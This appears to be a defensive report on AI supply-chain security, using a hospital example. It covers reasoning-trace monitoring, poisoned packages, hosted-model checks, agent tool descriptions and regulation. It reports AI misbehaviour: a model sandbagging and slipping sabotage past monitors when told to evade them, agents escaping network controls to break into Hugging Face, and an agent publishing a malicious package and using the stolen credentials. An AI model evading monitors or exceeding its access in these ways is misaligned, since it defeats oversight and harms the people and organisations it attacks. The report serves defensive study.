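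Some figures measure how often a model resists attacks, rather than whether a monitor would notice the attacks that succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the company's most capable broadly released model, gives a success rate of 99.79% against prompt injections hidden in outside material, up from 96.23%. That means failures fell from about 377 to 21 in every 10,000 attempts.

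### Reading the model's reasoning

The eight agencies also suggest choosing models that can "report internal processes and decision-making", and give reasoning models as an example. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers. If St Anne's model left out an allergy and its trace gave an odd phrase in the notes as the reason, staff would have found both the backdoor and its trigger.

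That makes traces attractive, but calling them a report of internal processes goes too far. Davies and Bearman list five conditions that must hold before traces are useful for monitoring:

- the model writes a trace and needs it for complex reasoning
- people can read the trace
- the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer
- the monitor recognises harmful behaviour in it
- the trace reveals more than the model's actions alone.

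The third condition is the hardest to check. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. It may need the extra computation from writing more tokens, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. No single test detects all three. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) likewise treats the links from computation to trace and from trace to monitor as separate, each with its own limits.

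A poisoned model might also produce a harmful output without writing any reasoning that leads to it. Someone who trained the model to omit allergies after a trigger could include ordinary-looking reasoning in the poisoned examples.

Customers of hosted models often can't read the trace. According to *Beyond Training*, a 2026 taxonomy of controls on AI in use, OpenAI gave customers summaries of its reasoning models' traces in May 2026 and withheld the original text. Anthropic offered full text or summaries, but some of its models omitted the reasoning by default. Developers have reason to withhold traces, since competitors could train their own models on them, and a trace may contain dangerous information that the answer leaves out. A hospital that followed the agencies' advice by buying a hosted reasoning model might get only a summary. If it ran an open-weight reasoning model on its own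 machines, it could read everything the model wrote.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Six months after the eight agencies published their advice, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its trace and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests undetected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

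Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9% for controlling its own reasoning, compared with 16.1% for Sol. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, also describes "significantly lower full-context monitorability" for most output lengths. Full-context monitors check the reasoning together with the rest of the model's activity.

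These results come mostly from tests in which people told Astra to hide. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the traces, and in its alignment tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Astra may have behaved better, but if the flags depended partly on reading its reasoning, some of the fall could come from misbehaviour that had become harder to see. In a note later added to the system card, OpenAI advised readers to interpret the lack of observed failures alongside the limits of its monitoring.

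Other companies have had similar difficulties. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible. They also report that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models.

The design of future models may matter more. Press reports say Astra uses a looped transformer, which can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

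OpenAI has kept and expanded the monitoring. Inside the company, monitoring systems check the full record of Astra's work with tools, including its reasoning, and page people who can stop it. OpenAI has added similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It regards monitoring as an additional layer of protection behind the model's training, and says it also needs ways to audit more than a model's reasoning.

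There is some evidence that this layer is worth having. OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor, if it had been running, would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Based on later testing, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident if they had covered the agents. Both claims are the company's own judgements.

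How much a clean trace should reassure investigators depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. If they think there is a 10% chance that a model is misbehaving in a particular case, and a monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If the monitor catches only 10%, the chance falls to about 9%, so they have learned almost nothing. Suspicious reasoning is useful in both cases, because a trace that describes leaving out an allergy gives staff something specific to check.

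St Anne's could therefore read the model's reasoning traces for letters that have already caused an alert, and investigate anything odd. It shouldn't close an alert just because the trace looks innocent. It should also avoid fine-tuning the model to stop writing suspicious reasoning, because Davies and Bearman warn that penalising such text can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour.

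### Logs full of patients' records

Every log of the letter model contains medical notes, and reasoning traces may repeat the same details in different words. Such a log is an attractive target for theft, as is the collection of letters used for fine-tuning.

NSA and its partners recommend encrypting logs and keeping the keys in a hardware security module. The data sheet adds that a system's outputs should generally have the same classification as its inputs. The drafts, and any logs that contain them, would then need the same protection as patient records. ETSI requires operators to tell users where and how the system stores and uses their data, including whether employees review it. If a vendor analyses the logs, the hospital also needs to know which of the vendor's staff can read them and in which country.

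NSA and its partners advise keeping log backups that nobody can alter, so that an intruder can't erase the evidence. This can conflict with privacy rules, which may require the hospital to delete a patient's data. One solution is to encrypt each patient's entries with a separate key and destroy that key when the data must be deleted, so that the entries stay in the log but nobody can read them.

The data sheet also lists masking as an option, which replaces real details with realistic false ones. Masking works well for counting medicines or measuring drift, but it could ruin a backdoor investigation because the software might replace the trigger. The hospital could use masked logs for routine statistics and keep the originals for a short period, accessible only to investigators.

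Deciding how long that period should be is harder, because researchers might announce a backdoor in OpenScribe a year after the hospital deleted its logs. St Anne's can prepare for this by keeping a permanent record of each letter's reference number and the hash of the model version that drafted it, with no medical details. The finished letters are in the patients' files, so staff could find every letter that the faulty version drafted and check the allergies it lists against the patient's record.

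## Software packages, hosted models and agents' tools

St Anne's can trace each letter to a model version because it keeps the weights on its own machines, where they change only when staff change them. Other parts of the letter service can change without the hospital's decision. A routine reinstall may install new versions of software libraries, the dictation company can replace its model overnight, and an AI agent may read new instructions from an outside server every time it runs.

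### How a bad package gets installed

Most AI software written in Python comes from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public website where anyone can publish a package. When a programmer installs a package by name, the installer also fetches every package it depends on, directly or indirectly. The installer usually takes the newest versions unless somebody has specified which ones to use.

Some attackers publish a package under a name that people will request by mistake. This is called name confusion, and typosquatting is its simplest form. An attacker might also learn the name of a package that St Anne's uses only internally and publish a public package with the same name and a higher version number. A badly configured installer may then choose the public one.

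In a dependency compromise, the attacker inserts malicious code into the genuine package, so the package's name is correct. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) notes that most malware on the site arrives as new packages, but malicious code in an established package reaches everyone who already uses it.

The eight-nation guidance treats packages much like any other software. NCSC-NZ's edition advises organisations to check packages with checksums, signatures or provenance tracking, scan them for malware and test them before use. It also advises them to give software only the permissions it needs (least privilege) and apply security patches.

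The agencies don't ask anyone to pin versions, which means recording the exact version of every package and installing only those. This is a serious omission, because an organisation that follows the advice to stay up to date without pinning may install a malicious release within minutes of publication. PyPI recommends pinning with a lock file that contains each package's version number and hash.

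### A cryptocurrency miner in an AI library

The agencies mention a 2024 compromise of an unnamed AI library in which users unknowingly installed cryptocurrency miners, programs that use the victim's processor to earn cryptocurrency for someone else. This matches the attack on Ultralytics, an image-recognition library that had almost 60 million downloads, according to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. On 4 December 2024, attackers published a version that downloaded a miner.

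*Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) describes how users found the compromise. One noticed that the code on PyPI differed from the project's source code on GitHub, and another saw their processor running at 100%. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the malicious versions were online for more than 12 hours.

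The attackers published these four versions by two routes. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that for the first two versions, they tampered with a cache used by the project's automated build system, which then built and published the malicious package with genuine attestations. The attestations helped investigators work out where the malicious code had entered, but they would also have reassured any user who checked them.

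The attackers uploaded the other two versions with an old publishing token, a kind of long-lived password, which nobody had revoked. These versions had no attestations, so a user who required attestations would have rejected them.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs call models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions that collected passwords, cloud keys and database credentials, then sent them to a domain resembling LiteLLM's own. The second version included a startup file, so its malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

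This was probably the most consequential attack on AI tooling that year. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). NHS Digital also issued an alert.

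Accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI says two hours and 32 minutes, and the times in the NHS alert span almost three hours. PyPI runs the site and removed the files, so its figure seems more reliable than LiteLLM's. A hospital searching its own records should still use the longest window. LiteLLM told users to check all installations made up to 16:00 that day, more than five hours after the upload.

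The malware was discovered partly by luck. At the company FutureSearch, a plug-in for the coding editor Cursor had pulled in LiteLLM as a dependency of another package. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* recounts that a bug made the malware start copies of itself until an engineer's machine crashed. The engineer had never chosen to install LiteLLM and might not have noticed the malware without the bug.

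PyPI used the download count to estimate how many users pin their versions. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in 152 minutes. The 119,000 malicious downloads are 46% of that, so PyPI concluded that between 40 and 50% of installations took the latest version. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs, were not affected because the image used pinned versions.

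It remains unclear how the attackers got in. LiteLLM believes they came through Trivy, a security scanner that its build system used. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* says the build system always installed the newest Trivy without checking a hash, and so would have installed a compromised version. But BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that a sample of build logs from 19 to 24 March showed only the clean version.

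### LiteLLM again in October

After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived credentials and began signing its Docker images, according to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. Neither measure stopped the next attack, in which, by LiteLLM's own account, its release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version on 21 October.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how this happened. In May, someone at the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system. Staff noticed and replaced the file but didn't revoke the key. In October, an attacker used it to access all the company's code, and then the accounts of two engineers.

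LiteLLM normally required approval for each release from a special account locked to a physical device in its office. That week it had relaxed the rule to release fixes faster, and any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker controlled two engineers' accounts and could therefore start and approve one.

The malicious version stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it after 27 minutes. Help Net Security reports that the attacker was testing cloud keys for access to AI models on Amazon's service about four and a half hours after the malware sent out the stolen data.

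### Which check would have stopped them

| Attack | Checking signatures or attestations | Installing only locked versions with hashes | Waiting three days before installing a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, first two versions | Passes | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Ultralytics, last two versions | Fails, because attestations are missing | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Nothing to compare, because the project had not yet adopted the system | Avoids it | Avoids it |
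| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Signature passes, but the build record names the wrong source | Avoids it | Avoids it |

The October build record for the Docker image listed its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", but the real project is "BerriAI/litellm". Software that only checked for a valid signature would have accepted the image, but it would have rejected the image if it had also compared the source with the expected name. This was also name confusion, but it occurred inside the supplier's build system, where customers would not normally think to look for it.

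Locking versions protected users in all four cases, if they had locked a clean version and didn't update during the attack. Everyone has to update eventually, so PyPI also suggests a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. Later attacks support this advice. In November 2026, for example, attackers put a credential stealer into Microsoft's official package for building AI agents. PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes and removed a second about eight minutes after upload, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

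If everyone waited three days to install new releases, fewer users would encounter problems and report them early, as the FutureSearch engineer did. But security companies also scan new releases, and three such companies caught the attack on Microsoft's package. Delayed security fixes are a more serious drawback, as they are when organisations hold back new model releases. LiteLLM warns that attackers with AI agents can work out a flaw from its published fix before users have updated. PyPI therefore advises exempting urgent security updates from the wait, which requires somebody to track which updates are urgent.

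Least privilege limits the damage when these other defences fail. The malware in Microsoft's package collected stored passwords and requested new access tokens from cloud services. In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder points out that changing passwords afterwards would therefore not be enough. He recommends installing packages from an internal collection of approved versions, deleting build machines after each job, and blocking outgoing connections to unapproved addresses. The hospital's letter program may need to reach only the patient records and the dictation company. If St Anne's blocked all other connections, a stealer in one of the program's packages would have trouble sending data out.

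### Signed firmware and verified boot

The packages run on an operating system, which depends on firmware in the computer and its graphics processor. An attacker who controls the firmware may be able to hide from every program above it. For AI hardware, the eight agencies want organisations to enforce signed drivers and firmware, enable verified boot, and manage the machines over a separate network with its own login and auditing.

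A graphics processor that enforces signed firmware accepts only updates with the manufacturer's valid signature. Verified boot checks signatures each time the computer starts. A small program that nobody can alter checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program then checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. If a check fails, the machine stops or starts in a recovery mode.

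This protection usually ends at the operating system. The hospital's machine could pass every stage and then load weights that an intruder had altered, so staff still have to verify the model separately. As with models, an old release with known flaws can still have a valid signature, so it will pass unless the device refuses to go back to earlier versions. The checks happen at startup, so they can't detect an intrusion into a server that has been running for six months.

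### Contracts for a model the hospital never receives

For the dictation service, all these machines belong to someone else. The agencies tell organisations to assess a vendor's security practices, vulnerability handling and track record, and to keep monitoring the vendor. They also tell organisations to identify subcontractors and make sure that suppliers report incidents when they discover them.

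These assessments can go out of date quickly. If a customer had asked LiteLLM in September how it approved releases, the company could truthfully have described the device in its office, but that answer would have been wrong by 21 October. A contract could require a vendor to tell customers when it relaxes a control it described during the assessment, though the agencies don't suggest this.

NCSC-NZ and its partners list terms that a contract could include: limits on using the customer's data for training, requirements about where the vendor keeps the data, audit rights, continuity of service and a division of responsibilities. They don't mention requiring the vendor to give notice before it changes the model. This may be the most important term for St Anne's, because the hospital's tests apply only to the model that staff tested.

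A useful clause would cover more than the model's name, because the vendor can change a model's behaviour without changing its version name, by compressing its weights, rewriting its standing instructions or altering a filter. St Anne's could ask the vendor to give 30 days' notice of such changes and to keep the old version available during that time, so that staff can compare the two. Emergency security fixes would need an exception, with notice afterwards.

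Audit rights let the hospital check whether the vendor keeps these promises. An auditor could compare the hash of the running weights with that of the version in the contract, and review the record of past changes. The audit covers only the machines and dates the auditor examines, and few hospitals could afford to send someone every month. It is cheaper for one independent auditor to inspect the service and report to all its customers. Small customers may have to accept whatever terms a large vendor offers. If so, St Anne's should prefer a service that lets customers select a fixed version.

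### Testing a hosted model from outside

A customer can also look for changes without the vendor's cooperation by sending the service test questions and comparing its answers with the expected model's. Asking the model for its name doesn't work, because its answer may come from its training data or the vendor's instructions.

Suppose St Anne's pays a company to host OpenScribe-7B without modifications. The company could save money by running a smaller or heavily compressed model instead. St Anne's has the genuine weights, so staff can run the same prompt many times on the hosted model and on their own copy, then compare the answers. They need many runs because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

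For one yes-or-no question, the genuine model answers "yes" 70% of the time. The table shows how many requests staff would need to send to each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, using a standard statistical test at the 5% significance level.

| What the company runs | "Yes" answers from the service | Requests to each model |
|---|---|---|
| A very different model | 50% | about 90 |
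| A lightly altered model | 65% | about 1,400 |
| The very different model for one request in ten, the genuine one for the rest | 68% | about 8,400 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why small or occasional substitutions are hard to catch. Detecting a difference one tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many requests, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. Staff could improve their chances of catching a substitution by using many varied prompts, since some may separate the two models much better than others.

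If the company recognised the test questions, it could send only those to the genuine model, so the hospital should mix tests with ordinary requests and change the tests often. Different chips or settings can also alter the answers slightly, so a difference doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. If the answers differ, the hospital should ask for an explanation and repeat the approval tests.

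St Anne's has no genuine copy of the dictation service's model to compare with. On the day staff approve the service, they can save its transcripts of a fixed set of recordings, then run the same set every week and compare the results. This shows whether the transcripts have changed, but not whether the company was running the promised model on the first day.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can produce signed evidence of what they are running. This is hardware attestation, and it goes a step further than verified boot, which protects a machine but doesn't tell an outsider anything. If the dictation company used such processors, the exchange could work like this:

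1. The hospital sends a random number.
2. The processor collects the hashes it recorded when the firmware and the dictation software started.
3. It signs these hashes together with the random number, using a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with an approved list.
5. The hospital encrypts its recordings so that only the software in that protected environment can read them.

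The random number prevents the company from resending an old report. Without the last step, the company could produce a report on one machine and process the recordings on another.

For the report to cover the model, the dictation software has to hash the weights when it loads them and include the hash. The hospital could then put that hash in its inventory instead of "unknown", even though it never receives the model, and the company wouldn't have to reveal its weights.

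A hash alone doesn't show which model it belongs to or whether the software secretly keeps recordings. An auditor with access to the model and the software would have to check both points. Attestation would then show that the company was still running what the auditor had seen, which makes an occasional audit much more valuable. The hospital also has to trust the hardware and the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken several designs of this kind. The eight-nation guidance recommends verified boot for hardware but doesn't mention attestation.

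### What an agent fetches while it works

An AI agent uses software tools to take actions such as searching records or sending a message. Many of these tools come from tool servers, which are programs that list the available actions for the agent and perform them on request. The server usually describes each tool in ordinary language, and the model reads the description along with its other instructions.

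The description of an agent's tool is part of the supply chain. Imagine that St Anne's hospital builds an agent to check letters for dangerous combinations of medicines, using another company's tool server. When the hospital approves the tool, its description specifies a list of medicines as input. A month later, someone changes the description to include the patient's full notes as well. The agent may then start sending out confidential records, even though the model's weights and the hospital's own software have not changed.

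| What the agent uses | How it can change after approval | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in on the hospital's machine | A new version, or a new version of one of its dependencies | Lock all versions with hashes |
| Another company's tool server | The company changes the program or its answers | Restrict what data the agent can send; add notice of changes to the contract |
| Tool description | The server supplies new text | Keep a hash of the approved text and stop if it differs |
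| Web pages and documents | Anyone who can edit them adds instructions | Require a person's approval before the agent sends or deletes anything |
| The agent's settings file | Malware or a colleague edits it | Restrict who can write to it and compare it with the approved copy |

The table applies ordinary supply-chain advice to agents, and some of these attacks have already happened. Malicious LiteLLM code reached FutureSearch through a plug-in that connected an agent to outside tools. In May and June 2026, two waves of self-spreading malware hit developers' machines and exploited the settings files of coding assistants such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. The first wave compromised more than 170 packages.

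Isolating an agent doesn't protect the computer on which someone installs its software. Tensorlake is a platform that runs agents and the code they write in isolated environments. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes malware that researchers found in October 2026 in the package developers use to connect to Tensorlake. The malware ran on the developer's own computer during installation, outside Tensorlake's protections. In some circumstances, it could also wipe the victim's home directory if they revoked a stolen token, so anyone cleaning up after it should disconnect the machine before revoking anything.

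The eight agencies say little about agents. They warn that agents may raise their own security concerns, refer readers to specialised advice such as OWASP's list of ten major risks for language-model applications, and note that new protocols for communication between machines can complicate firewalls. Their call to identify all suppliers and subcontractors would reasonably include tool servers, but they don't say so. The five-country guidance on agents is a separate document, so an organisation that read only the supply-chain guidance could easily overlook this part of its system.

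### Agents that attack suppliers

Agents can also carry out attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a model it had used only internally, and says the models' actions went against the goals of their assigned tasks. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the research institute METR counted roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face over six days.

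SC Media reports that the agents ran code on 41 machines that Hugging Face uses to process datasets, and reached private repositories and credentials. This raised the possibility that they had altered models that thousands of organisations download. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or software supply chain. At that point the company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

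That finding is reassuring, but it comes from Hugging Face, whose systems the agents had entered. St Anne's could check its own model independently, using the hashes in its registry or the developer's signature. Users of unsigned models who had kept no hashes would have to rely on the company's investigation.

The agents also exploited the software OpenAI uses to store packages for internal use, which helped them get past the company's network restrictions. Paulsen's advice to install from an internal collection is still good, but that collection becomes a valuable target and needs the same protection as the systems it supplies.

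An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI during an evaluation. The setup instructions had mentioned a package that didn't exist, and the agent presumably used that name. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security scanner that installed the package to examine it. This exposed credentials that the agent then used to enter a security company's systems.

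A three-day wait would have kept the package off ordinary users' machines. But a scanner has to examine new packages immediately, so it should run them on an isolated machine that holds no useful credentials, as the hospital does when it quarantines a model. OWASP, whose roundup of incidents SC Media summarises, recommends that organisations running agents improve network isolation, give the agents narrower credentials and control their ability to publish software. It warns that instructions in a prompt can't reliably contain an agent.

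Hugging Face's response to the break-in also showed a weakness of hosted models. Its security team tried to use leading models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked material containing attack commands, so the team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. If St Anne's plans to use a hosted model to investigate an intrusion, staff should test beforehand whether the service accepts such logs, and keep a model they can run themselves in case it blocks them.

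## Which recommendations are binding and on whom

None of the checks in the preceding sections is compulsory just because an agency recommended it. If St Anne's never verifies OpenScribe's signature, the eight agencies can't fine the hospital, but it might be breaking a contract that requires verification or a law that requires reasonable security for medical records.

| Form | Who can enforce it | Result of ignoring it | Example |
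|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nobody | None directly | Eight-nation guidance |
| Technical standard | Nobody, unless a contract or law invokes it | The organisation can't truthfully claim to conform | ETSI EN 304 223 |
| Contract condition | The other party | Lost payment, damages or termination | Security clauses for a Pentagon supplier |
| Law | A regulator or court | Fines, or a ban on selling the product | EU Cyber Resilience Act |

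Non-binding guidance can still matter after something goes wrong. If a poisoned model harms a patient, a court or insurer may ask whether the hospital took reasonable care, and the published guidance is an obvious benchmark.

### From advice on hashes to a European Standard

Recommendations can become firmer over time, as the advice to publish model hashes did. The UK-led guidelines of November 2023 recommended that developers share hashes or signatures of their model files so that users could validate the files. The UK's code of practice of January 2025 made this a numbered provision for developers, but the code was voluntary.

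ETSI then took over the British text. In *Polish presidency AI workshop*, Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee on securing AI, describes the first ETSI version as based on the public consultation about the UK code. ETSI published that version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December. The standard requires developers to publish hashes. Wired-Gov reports that the UK will update its code to match the standard.

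Adoption created one obligation, which applied to national standards bodies and not to anyone who makes or uses AI. These bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish the standard as their own and withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. Estonia's catalogue entry for the ETSI standard, valid there since 31 December 2025, lists "None" under directives or regulations.

A developer therefore has to publish hashes only if it claims to follow the standard, or if a contract or law requires it to. St Anne's would have trouble using a contract for this. It downloaded OpenScribe for free under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the model "as is" and includes no commitment to publish hashes. The hospital does have a contract with the dictation company, but the hash provision doesn't apply because that company never makes its model components available to the hospital. St Anne's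 would need to write its own clause for the dictation service, such as a right to have an auditor compare hashes.

### Thirteen principles and 72 provisions

ETSI divides EN 304 223 into five phases of an AI system's life, which contain 13 principles, each with numbered provisions. SecurityBrief UK's *ETSI sets global baseline for AI cyber security with new standard* (2025) reported 72 "trackable requirements" in the April specification. The December standard also has 72 provisions, but 23 use only "should" and are recommendations. In the table, a provision is a requirement if it contains "shall" anywhere.

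| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Requirements | Recommendations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1 to 4: awareness, design, risk management, human responsibility | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5 to 9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10: communication with users | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11 and 12: updates, monitoring | 8 | 3 | 5 |
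| Secure end of life | 13: disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Maintenance is the only phase in which recommendations outnumber requirements.

The duties fall mainly on developers, system operators and data custodians. Data custodians control the data and the permissions to use it. One organisation can have several roles. St Anne's has all three for its letter model, because it fine-tuned the model, runs it and controls the letters. For the dictation service it is mainly a system operator. Its doctors are end-users, and the standard puts almost no duties on them, apart from protecting sensitive data. The standard is not intended for academics who build systems only for research.

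Several provisions require less than they first appear to. Developers must keep an audit trail of the system's design, but giving the documentation to operators is only recommended ("should"). They must also record how they obtained public training data, but recording the page addresses and dates that would let them look for a reported poisoning is only recommended. The standard describes some developer provisions as "less applicable" to systems involving open-source models but doesn't list them.

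An operator can use a poorly documented model, but it must write down its reasons, assess the risk, add controls and share the explanation with its users. ETSI gives the lack of any other supplier as an example of a reason. St Anne's could therefore conform while using OpenScribe, whose original training data is unknown, provided it told its doctors so. This exception seems sensible, since few open-weight models would qualify without it.

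The standard can also spread from customer to supplier. Anyone who works with an external provider has to carry out due diligence and "should" make sure the provider follows it too. If a large health service adopted the standard, hundreds of its suppliers might face the same questions without any new law.

### Who decides whether a system conforms

EN 304 223 doesn't specify whether a supplier should assess itself, be inspected by its customer, or have an independent body examine and certify its system. It lists TS 104 216, the separate specification on assessment, among documents that are "not required for conformance". According to Wired-Gov, ETSI was still developing TS 104 216 in January 2026, after it had published EN 304 223. Early claims to conform therefore rested on each organisation's own reading of the standard.

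Some provisions are simple to assess. To check the hash provision, an assessor downloads the model, finds the published hashes and recomputes them. But developers and operators "shall ensure" that their systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. Nobody can show that a language model withstands every attack, so an assessor would have to choose which attacks to test and what failure rate to accept, and two honest assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

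A customer who wants to use EN 304 223 in a contract should therefore name the provisions that matter and the evidence required for each. If the contract says only that "the supplier conforms to EN 304 223", both sides would be left arguing after an incident about what that means.

### NIST's unfinished overlays and profile

US federal agencies already have to apply security controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls and explaining how to apply them. Overlays for AI could therefore affect agencies more directly than another guide would.

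NIST's control overlays for AI systems are not ready. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned use cases, from fine-tuning a predictive model to running several agents together. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026 to comply with the executive order on "super intelligence". On that date, the newest document on the project's page was an annotated outline from January, with comments due by 13 February. NIST (2026) plans to include the outline in two reports, 8605 and 8605A. The outline covers predictive AI, so a federal hospital with a letter model like St Anne's would have to wait for the overlay on generative models.

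NIST's second project is a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defences that use AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025, which received more than 1,400 comments according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). NIST held three working sessions in April and May, but its *Cyber SI Profile* still has the status "Reviewing Comments". According to a law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, NIST intends the overlays to complement the profile with further guidance on implementation.

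SP 800-218A, NIST's secure development practices for generative AI, is voluntary and is the only one of these texts in final form. NIST (2025) suggested that linking these practices to the SP 800-53 controls would help developers, "resources pending". NIST also intends to draw on SP 800-218A for the overlays. If the overlays keep its practice of publishing hashes or signatures, an agency could one day find that practice in a mandatory set of controls.

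### The end of the federal attestation form

Until January 2026, federal agencies could use certain third-party software only after getting a signed form in which the producer attested that it followed secure development practices. This requirement applied whether or not the software contained AI.

The White House budget office withdrew the requirement on 23 January. Its director, Vought (2026), called the old process "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* and criticised it for neglecting insecure hardware. The two-page memorandum contains no figures on costs or on how well the forms had worked.

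| | Before 23 January 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Signed form on secure development | Required for covered software | Each agency may ask for it |
| Software bill of materials | Agencies could ask for one | Agencies may require one on request, by contract |
| Inventory of the agency's software | Required | Required, along with hardware |
| Rules for judging suppliers | Largely common to all agencies | Each agency writes its own, based on risk |

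The remaining duties therefore fall on the agencies that buy software. A producer must supply an SBOM or sign the form only if an agency asks. Vought advises agencies that choose an SBOM clause for a cloud platform to request an SBOM covering the live production environment, which is the part that would help a customer of a hosted model.

Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) interprets the change as a move away from "one-size fits-all" security. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) notes that the earlier materials remain available as discretionary resources. The change is defensible because a self-signed form is weak evidence of security. But the common form let a small company answer the same questions once, and it may now face a different set from every agency.

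### The defence act for 2026

Congress went further for the military in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025 and has three sections on the security of AI that the Pentagon uses.

| Section | Main requirement | Who has to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A security policy for all the department's AI, and a review of current practice | The Pentagon | Policy within 180 days; report to Congress by 31 August 2026 |
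| 1513 | A security framework, followed by contract rules | The Pentagon first, then its AI contractors | None for the framework or the rules |
| 1532 | No use or purchase of AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer or covered nations | The Pentagon | |

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires the policy to address threats including serialisation attacks, model tampering and supply chain attacks. The Pentagon must therefore have a policy on malicious model files, but it can decide whether that policy bans pickle. In August, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* noted that the department had not yet given Congress the report, which was due in three weeks. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

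Section 1513 matters more to suppliers. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), it covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, and it extends to weights, training data, source code and evaluation software. Its framework must address data poisoning and tampering. It should draw on NIST's SP 800 series and build on existing programmes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which defence contractors show that they meet security requirements. The Pentagon must then change its purchasing rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework.

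This is one way advice could become binding. If the Pentagon copied NIST's advice on hashes and signatures into its framework and then into a contract clause, a supplier that published neither would be in breach. But the law also requires the Pentagon to weigh each requirement's benefits against how much it would slow AI development, so the Pentagon may never adopt such a clause.

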